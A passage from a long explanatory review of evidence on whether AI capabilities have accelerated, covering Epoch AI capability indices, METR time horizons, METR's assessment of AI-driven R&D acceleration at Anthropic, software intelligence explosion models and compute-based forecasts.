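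Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared the fits using AIC and BIC, two criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured two lines, by about 13 to 1 on AIC and 6 to 1 on BIC. Epoch AI also randomly resampled the record-setting models 2,000 times, and two lines scored better in 90% of the resamples on AIC and about 80% on BIC. The size and date of the speed-up are much less certain. The 90% interval for its size runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the date could be anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024.

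A later comparison by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, separates reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, from other models. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Since then the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The trend line for reasoning models also started 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models on the day OpenAI released o1-mini, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

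A curve can fit past scores well and still predict future ones badly, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted. It fitted each curve to the early part of each data set, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall for the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did about as well on individual measures, so the test supports a speed-up but does not establish its shape.

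### The same change in time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known time horizons. Epoch AI's data include these results for OpenAI's models, at a 50% success rate:

| Model | Version released | Reasoning model? | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5.4 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | No | 9.2 |
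| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 91 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 137 |

The time horizon grew 1.7-fold in the 20 months between GPT-4 and this version of GPT-4o, and more than sixfold in the 11 months between o1-preview and GPT-5. Individual values are rough; the interval for GPT-5 runs from 67 to 271 minutes.

Estimates of the speed-up differ. Epoch AI searched METR's data for a change in the growth rate and found that growth was 40% faster from October 2024. METR has since released a new version of the test that adds more long tasks and removes some flawed ones. Using that version, *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, which is roughly twice as fast on a logarithmic scale.

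### Doubts about the bend

The most obvious objection to crediting reasoning models with the speedup is that its estimated start, April 2024, is five months before the first reasoning model. Even the end of the 90% interval comes before that model.

The fitting method can partly explain why the estimated speed-up came before reasoning models. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, so the fit could not include a jump. If scores both jumped and began to rise faster in September 2024, lines that have to meet would do so before then. For example, the lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, when extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model was available.

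One data point may also have made the estimated date of the speedup too early. Epoch AI's first data set has a single entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. Its later data list the May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7, so the first analysis probably dated the September version's score to May.

A more serious problem is that the bend could be the end of a pause after GPT-4, with progress then resuming at close to its old pace. In the data behind the first analysis, the best score rose by about 17 points between mid-December 2021 and GPT-4's release in March 2023, or 13 points a year, but by less than two points over the next 13 months. The scores from before 2023 are too uncertain to rule this explanation out. The interval for the score of Google's GLaM, the leading model of December 2021, runs from 89 to 116. Epoch AI found that leaving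 out the models from before 2023 hardly changed its conclusions, but the shorter series starts only weeks before GPT-4, so the pause makes up most of its early part.

The same pause lowers the average for non-reasoning models in the comparison with reasoning models. That average, 6 points a year, combines a nearly flat first year with a climb of about 11 points a year from April 2024 to GPT-4.5. Models without reasoning therefore sped up too, so reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

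The units of the index also depend on modelling choices. In its mathematics index, Epoch AI gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b and a slope a. The probability of a correct answer is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of answering it correctly. When a = 1, each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. Epoch AI then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as they do on the ECI. Other anchor scores would change the number of points gained per year but not the ratio between two rates of progress. That ratio does depend on treating equal steps in ability as equal amounts of progress, and such a choice can matter a lot. For example, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of time horizons, which turns steady exponential growth into a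 straight line. Without the logarithm, the same growth would look like continual acceleration.

Finally, the tests favour tasks whose answers a computer can check. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics. Epoch AI also examined WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. A single straight line fitted those scores best. This could mean that developers' recent training has not helped much under such conditions. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most changes of pace.

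The evidence for some speed-up on tasks with checkable answers is still good, since three partly independent measures show it and later models have stayed on the steeper trend line. The estimate that progress doubled in speed is less certain, because it depends partly on how the year after GPT-4 is treated.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

Growth in training compute does not explain the change. The compute used to train the largest language models had already been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, and no estimate shows that rate rising in 2024. The best models used less compute than the trend implied. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about three times as much training compute, with a plausible range from the same amount to ten times as much.

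Developers changed how they used compute in two ways at about this time. One was to use much more reinforcement learning after pre-training, the main training run. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Unlike pre-training, reinforcement learning can reward a line of reasoning that no one wrote down, as long as the answer is right. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, which are also the areas where progress sped up most clearly.

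The other change was to use more compute for each answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP, and an answer that follows 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16, a hundred times as much, with the same weights and training compute. An ECI score therefore depends partly on how long the testers let a model reason. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from a setting with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

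Epoch AI does not try to separate the two causes, because developers adopted them within a few months of each other and each makes the other more useful. For example, a model gains little from 50,000 tokens of reasoning until it has been trained to use them well.

Compute for reinforcement learning could also grow unusually fast because it started from a small base. A tenfold increase raises a model's total training compute by only 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total, but makes the total 5.5 times as large if it starts at half. Epoch AI's notes on its compute estimates suggest that developers moved quickly through this range. The notes put reinforcement learning at about 10% of pre-training compute for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and at between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4, released three months later. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will therefore slow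 once reinforcement learning is a sizeable share of spending on compute. The growth of language models' training compute slowed in a similar way around 2020.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By late 2025, AI models were doing a growing share of the programming and experiments in AI research, which may also have sped up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this speeds up research and development (R&D) at a leading company.

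Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge but did not pay for the work. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not get unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

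The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes scores for unreleased models. METR estimates that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The baseline period falls almost entirely after the ECI's growth sped up in 2024, so this would be a further acceleration.

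When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

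As a rough check, Anthropic's best public ECI score rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 22.4 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But nearly a third of that later gain came from Claude Fable 5, which was released 12 days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points more. If the comparison stops at Opus 4.8, the later rate is only 1.3 times the earlier one. The ratio is also about 1.3 if the comparison runs to the end of the data on 1 September, because no Anthropic model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by then.

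When scores move in such large steps, it is hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump at Mythos, its largest family of models, with no change in the underlying rate, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous forum post, dprkay (2026) replots METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. On that reading, progress did accelerate, but by less than 1.9-fold.

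METR's estimate differed from what outsiders had expected. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold during 2026, while Anthropic's own estimate, published some weeks before METR's, was at least 1.5-fold.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

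Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic explained that the missing details could help other AI developers move faster. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI, and Mowshowitz says they cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR did publish its highest-level conclusions and a table describing the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Even the full evidence might therefore not persuade every reader.

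Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. She worked out that AI would have to make individual researchers much more than twice as fast to double the overall pace of progress, for three reasons.

Effective compute grows through better methods and more training compute, and growth in training compute has not sped up. If methods supply half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, they have to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

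Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute unchanged, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

The third reason is that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need even more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes each researcher about ten times as fast, and Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them and Cotra's estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

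Karthik Tadepalli disputes the assumption about experiment compute in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). If AI makes researchers much faster, a company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test more ideas. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If labour and R&D compute both increase tenfold, so does progress. The extra labour alone would multiply progress by 3.5 and the extra compute by 2.8, so labour would account for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the acceleration probably has causes other than AI and compute, and Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below 50%.

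This does not contradict METR's finding about training compute, because the compute used for experiments is separate from the compute used for the final training run. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a large increase in R&D compute is plausible. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI caused the purchase, but the speed-up would have been much smaller without the chips. The distinction matters for policy, and Tadepalli argues that his result favours rules that restrict R&D compute.

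AI's share also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. The policy sets a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

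Measuring such changes is becoming harder as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that this is true of the abilities that matter most for AI research.

### Would the acceleration continue on fixed compute?

If AI improves AI research, better models should lead to even faster research. In the extreme case, called a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms would keep accelerating research without any new chips. Anthropic's experience does not test this, since its compute grew quickly throughout.

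In simple models of such an explosion, the outcome depends on one ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which doubles research inputs. If r is above 1, efficiency then more than doubles again, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and progress slows.

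Scale-dependent innovations can make the estimate of r too high, because some of the measured growth in efficiency came from larger training runs, which a company with fixed compute would not have. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who measures the gain at the larger scale will record a fourfold improvement, most of which would not have appeared at the original scale.

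Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the bias is small in practice. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that companies measure progress by comparing each leading model with the one before. Little time passes between the two, so compute grows by a small factor rather than a thousandfold. His example, also with invented numbers, starts with a company that trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with three times as much:

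| Invented example | Usual comparison | Compute held at the 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute with 2026 methods | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Compute that 2025 methods would need to match the result | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Gain from better methods | 3.3-fold | 2.5-fold |

The new methods show a 3.3-fold gain in the usual comparison. The right-hand column shows the gain they would produce without extra compute, which is the relevant figure for an intelligence explosion with fixed compute.

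The difference between a 2.5-fold and a 3.3-fold gain matters more when r is close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller gain is about 76% of the larger one, so an estimated r of 1.5 would fall to 1.14 and still imply an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91 and imply a slowdown. The correction would be larger for methods that depend strongly on scale. In Davidson's example, tripling the compute makes the new methods' advantage 1.33 times as large. With the exponents fitted to small LSTMs and transformers, it would become about 1.5 times as large, though few innovations are likely to depend on scale as much as the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

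Other estimates suggest that r could be close enough to 1 for this to matter. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a more detailed model, in which AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task and also do each task with less compute. Neither improvement can replace the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough for a software intelligence explosion, while efficiency is borderline. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

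Davidson's reply also leaves open how researchers would discover scale-dependent innovations. If an idea helps only in large training runs, automated researchers with small experiment budgets may test it, see no benefit and drop it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by one of the researchers behind *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, argues that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, so a shortage of compute could hold back a software-only explosion. Correcting the measured gain does not answer this objection. A company on fixed compute could still run a few large experiments by giving up many small ones, and AI researchers might learn to predict from small runs which ideas will improve with scale. But the field took two years to find the Chinchilla correction, which suggests that such predictions are difficult.

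Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that scale dependence can support the case for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model. Companies could measure the bias Davidson describes by training models with their newest methods at last year's scale, and he asks them to publish the results.

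## Forecasting capability gains from these trends

Forecasters have two main ways to predict future models' capabilities from these trends. They can fit a line to a measure of capability over time and extend it. Or they can project training compute and software progress, multiply the two to get effective compute, and convert that into capability. The first method does not require a theory of why models improve, so it cannot account for a change in the causes. The second can account for such a change, but it requires estimates of how fast each cause will grow and how effective compute converts into capability, all of which are uncertain.

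### Extending a capability trend

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) fits one capability score per model to the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its scale works like the ECI but has different units. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best score rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend gives a best score of about 4.4 in October 2028. The gain over GPT-5 would be about 1.7 times as large as GPT-5's gain over GPT-4.

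A score of 4.4 means little by itself, so the researchers also converted scores into time horizons. They compared the two measures for models that had both and found

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × score − 4.58)

The forecast for October 2028 is a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The published formula does not quite reproduce this. A score of 4.4 gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks at 24 hours a day or 48 weeks at 40 hours a week. Rounding could explain part of the mismatch, because an increase of 0.1 in the score lengthens the horizon by 45%.

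The forecast also depends on which years the line is fitted to. In the same data, the best score rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. Three years at the later rate would add 2.1 units rather than 1.65.

### Converting effective compute into capability

The second method needs a conversion rate between compute and capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates one from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, Meta used much the same methods and data for models of different sizes, so differences in score should mostly reflect training compute. On average, the score rose by k = 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or by 0.39 for a tenfold increase. If software progress works like extra compute, then

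gain per year = k × (ln of compute growth + ln of software growth)

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and the gain is 0.168 × (1.50 + 1.10) = 0.44 units a year.

This can be converted to ECI points by comparing two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 1.81 units and 130 points, and GPT-5 has 2.65 units and 150 points, so one unit corresponds to about 23.8 points. The same rate predicts the ECI scores of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o3 to within about a point. The projected gain is therefore 10.4 points a year, with 6.0 from compute and 4.4 from software. After two years, effective compute would be 182 times as large and the best score would be about 21 points higher, a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

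This is slower than the line in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which rises by about 13 points a year, and the ECI's 14 points a year for reasoning models. The conversion rate may explain the difference. It was 0.12 for one Llama generation and 0.20 for another, which would put the gain between 7.4 and 12.4 points a year. None of those models was a reasoning model, so the rate may not apply to compute spent on reinforcement learning.

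A faster rate of software progress would also close the gap. The paper's main estimate is roughly sixfold a year, and a 5.9-fold rate gives a projection of 0.55 units. But this agreement is not confirmation, because the researchers calculated software progress as the part of the capability trend that compute did not explain. Adding it back to compute returns the original trend. A forecaster learns something new from the second method only if the software estimate comes from other evidence, or if one of the growth rates is about to change.

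### Forecasts and scores in November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored a record 174 on the ECI, above the level extrapolated from the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra.

However, Epoch AI had changed the scale in the meantime. It fitted the trend to the scores it had on 1 September and later switched to a Bayesian method, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Some published scores moved further, such as GPT-6 Astra's, which rose from 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* to 169 in November. New benchmark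 results, as well as the new method, may have contributed to that rise.

The strongest models are the most likely to get perfect benchmark scores, which make their ability hard to estimate. The curve that links ability to scores approaches 100% but never reaches it, so a perfect score would fit best with unlimited ability. One remedy is to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the choice of replacement affects the results.

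With those reservations, the forecasts for the day of Claude Fable 5.2's release compare as follows. The first two start from GPT-5's score in August 2025.

| Forecast or result | ECI score |
|---|---|
| 4.5-fold compute and threefold software growth | 163 |
| Trend from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 166 (163–170) |
| Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models | 168 (164–174) |
| Previous record, GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
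| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

All three central forecasts were too low. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch AI's trend, or five months ahead of schedule, which is roughly at the upper end of the 90% prediction interval. If the new method raised its score by three points, as it did GPT-6 Astra's, adjusting for that would halve the lead. The lead also depends on the date of the comparison, since the best score one day earlier was only about a point above the trend.

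Bogaart and colleagues caution that the score is a single data point, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a reason for such caution. It tested a method for detecting changes of pace on simulated benchmark results. The method usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

A single index can also be accurate on average but inaccurate for particular skills. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, a difference equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Even a correct forecast of the index may be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met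 the organisation's standard for an employee.

### The predicted plateau in time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used time horizons to argue that progress might soon level off. They fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. An S-curve looks exponential at first, rises fastest at its inflection point and then flattens. In their fit, the inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they posted the paper.

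They wanted to show that the same data could support either continued exponential growth or a plateau. They considered both plausible and did not claim to have a rigorous forecast. Their curve did fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

That comparison favours the S-curve, though, because the S-curve has three adjustable numbers and the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues judged both by how well they matched the data they were fitted to. They also measured errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons most of the weight. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds 144 to the squared error, while predicting ten minutes for a model with a five-minute horizon adds only 25, even though the second forecast is twice the true value.

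The simple S-curve failed almost immediately. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The models released on either side of the inflection point, o3 and GPT-5, had horizons of 91 and 137 minutes, so the ceiling should be between about 3 and 4.5 hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last model in the data, and its horizon was about 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

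Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which has held up better. They treated a model's horizon as its base ability multiplied by a factor for reasoning, each following its own S-curve:

horizon ∝ base × (1 + constant × reasoning)

In this fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its inflection point in June 2026. The recent rapid growth would then come from one new technology, reasoning, in its steepest phase, and growth would slow unless another new technology followed.

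METR's November 2026 update shows no sign that growth is slowing. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks to the test, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks the best models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. This does not yet refute the two-part model, because a curve is still rising quickly just after its inflection point, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about three months after the predicted date of that point.

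The update also supports the formula linking capability scores to time horizons, which was fitted to much weaker models. The formula gives a horizon of 36 hours for GPT-6 Astra's original ECI score of 166 and 57 hours for its revised score of 169, on either side of a 40-hour working week.

Individual forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting horizons of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He found that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run, so progress had sped up, but less than those arguments suggested.

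A forecast made the next year erred in the opposite direction. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours and that she had raised her estimate a little to allow for the possible speed-up. By March she considered her forecast much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, reached the upper end of her range months before the end of the year.

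### What a time horizon can support

These comparisons assume that an hour on METR's scale means the same thing each year. METR revised its tasks in January 2026 as well as in November. In its notes on the January revision, METR (2026) warned that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that growth rates for the old and new versions are not directly comparable over the whole period. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

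Errors in those human times affect the length of the horizons more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. At a doubling every 3.6 months, such an error moves the date of a milestone by only a little over four months. METR may also have hired stronger people for its harder tasks, an untested bias that could make the doubling time wrong as well.

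Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor also does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks were for 26 AI models without assuming a steady relation between difficulty and length. Difficulty barely rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about five minutes and o1 had one of 39 minutes, so part of the rapid growth in late 2024 may reflect the small rise in difficulty over this range. This cannot explain the later growth from 39 minutes to a working week, because difficulty rises fairly steadily with length beyond 30 minutes.

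A more basic question is how much the tasks resemble real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two tests of judgment from the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend on tasks that a program can check may therefore not carry over to choosing a research direction.

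Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures published by OpenAI and Google on the internal use of their models. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap means that a forecast for METR's self-contained tasks is a poor forecast for messy internal projects, but it does not make METR's results wrong, because the two kinds of work are different things to measure. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

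### If growth in compute slows

A projection from effective compute, unlike a trend line, can show what would happen if developers scaled up their training runs more slowly, but the result depends on whether software would keep improving at the same rate.

Software progress might slow if compute growth slows, because experiments need chips and scale-dependent innovations need larger training runs. The table compares two extreme assumptions. In one, software improves threefold a year regardless of compute growth. In the other, the logarithm of software growth stays proportional to the logarithm of compute growth.

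| Yearly growth of compute | Gain in ECI points if software is independent | Software growth if tied to compute | Gain in ECI points if tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 10.4 | 3-fold | 10.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 8.1 | 1.95-fold | 6.3 |
| None | 4.4 | None | 0 |

The two assumptions give the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing at its old rate, so past data are little help in choosing between them. If compute growth falls to 2.5-fold a year, the yearly gain shrinks by about 40% under the tied assumption but only 23% under the independent one.

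Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a version of the tied assumption. They start with two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute C:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithmic quality improves at a rate that depends on its current level and on the compute used for experiments, E:

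dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

When β is above zero, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For this rate to stay steady, A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, so the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times that of experiment compute. If experiment and training compute grow at the same rate, the growth rate of effective compute is proportional to that shared rate.

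Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates up to 2025, which implies that the time horizon is a power of effective compute. The growth rate of time horizons is then proportional to the growth rate of a company's compute for research and training, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve for a while, but more and more slowly.

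Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which contains models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, or 95% after a correction for models trained on an inefficient balance of parameters and text. The researchers do not consider this decisive, because they estimated many of the horizons from other benchmarks and the relation flattened somewhat for the largest models.

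One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Suppose horizons double every six months until the end of 2028 and every 12 months after that. A milestone that is still two doublings away at the end of 2028 arrives one year late, and one that is six doublings away arrives three years late. Horizons at 80% success are shorter than those at 50%, so they need more doublings to reach a given length when the slowdown begins.

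The dates already look too late. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is a working week, a working month of about 160 hours is two doublings away. At the current pace, models would reach it about seven months after Astra's release, well before the projected slowdown. The proportional relation may still hold for more distant milestones, but progress sped up after 2024 without faster growth in training compute, so the steady growth the derivation assumes has ended.

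The most disputable assumption is that experiment compute limits research and labour does not. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a software-only explosion. They also sketch a version with human researchers that gives the same result if a company slows its hiring along with its chip purchases. If AI systems did the research, labour would no longer depend on hiring, because their number and quality can grow without it.

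Recent evidence is mixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that if AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research, the most severe compute bottlenecks cannot exist, though milder ones could still appear later. He also notes that progress could slow considerably without larger training runs if much of it depends on scale-dependent algorithms, but he counts METR's statement that it foresaw no bottlenecks as evidence against this. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, go further. Based on METR's estimate, they now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff in 2027. The most bullish of them had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

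### Whether training runs can keep growing

Some slowdown in the growth of training compute seems hard to avoid in the long run. If training runs stop getting longer near the limit of 8.6 months, they can grow only by using more computing power at once, and no run can use more than its developer has.

The earlier rough estimate put GPT-6 Astra's cluster at about 15% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. World computing capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate while its largest run kept growing 4.5-fold a year, the run's share would rise 1.8-fold a year and reach 100% in a little over three years. If OpenAI's total instead kept up its recent fourfold annual growth, the share would take 16 years to reach 100%, but no company can outgrow world supply for that long.

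Developers can respond by building larger clusters or by linking several sites for one run. Linking sites means a run no longer has to fit in a single data centre, which could keep the 4.5-fold trend going for some years. But it only raises the share of existing chips that one run can use. Raising that share from 15% to 60% would make the largest run four times as big, worth about 5.5 ECI points at the conversion rate used above, and a developer can do this only once. It would also take chips away from experiments, which would slow software progress if researchers depend on those experiments.

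### Whether anyone could foresee another transformer

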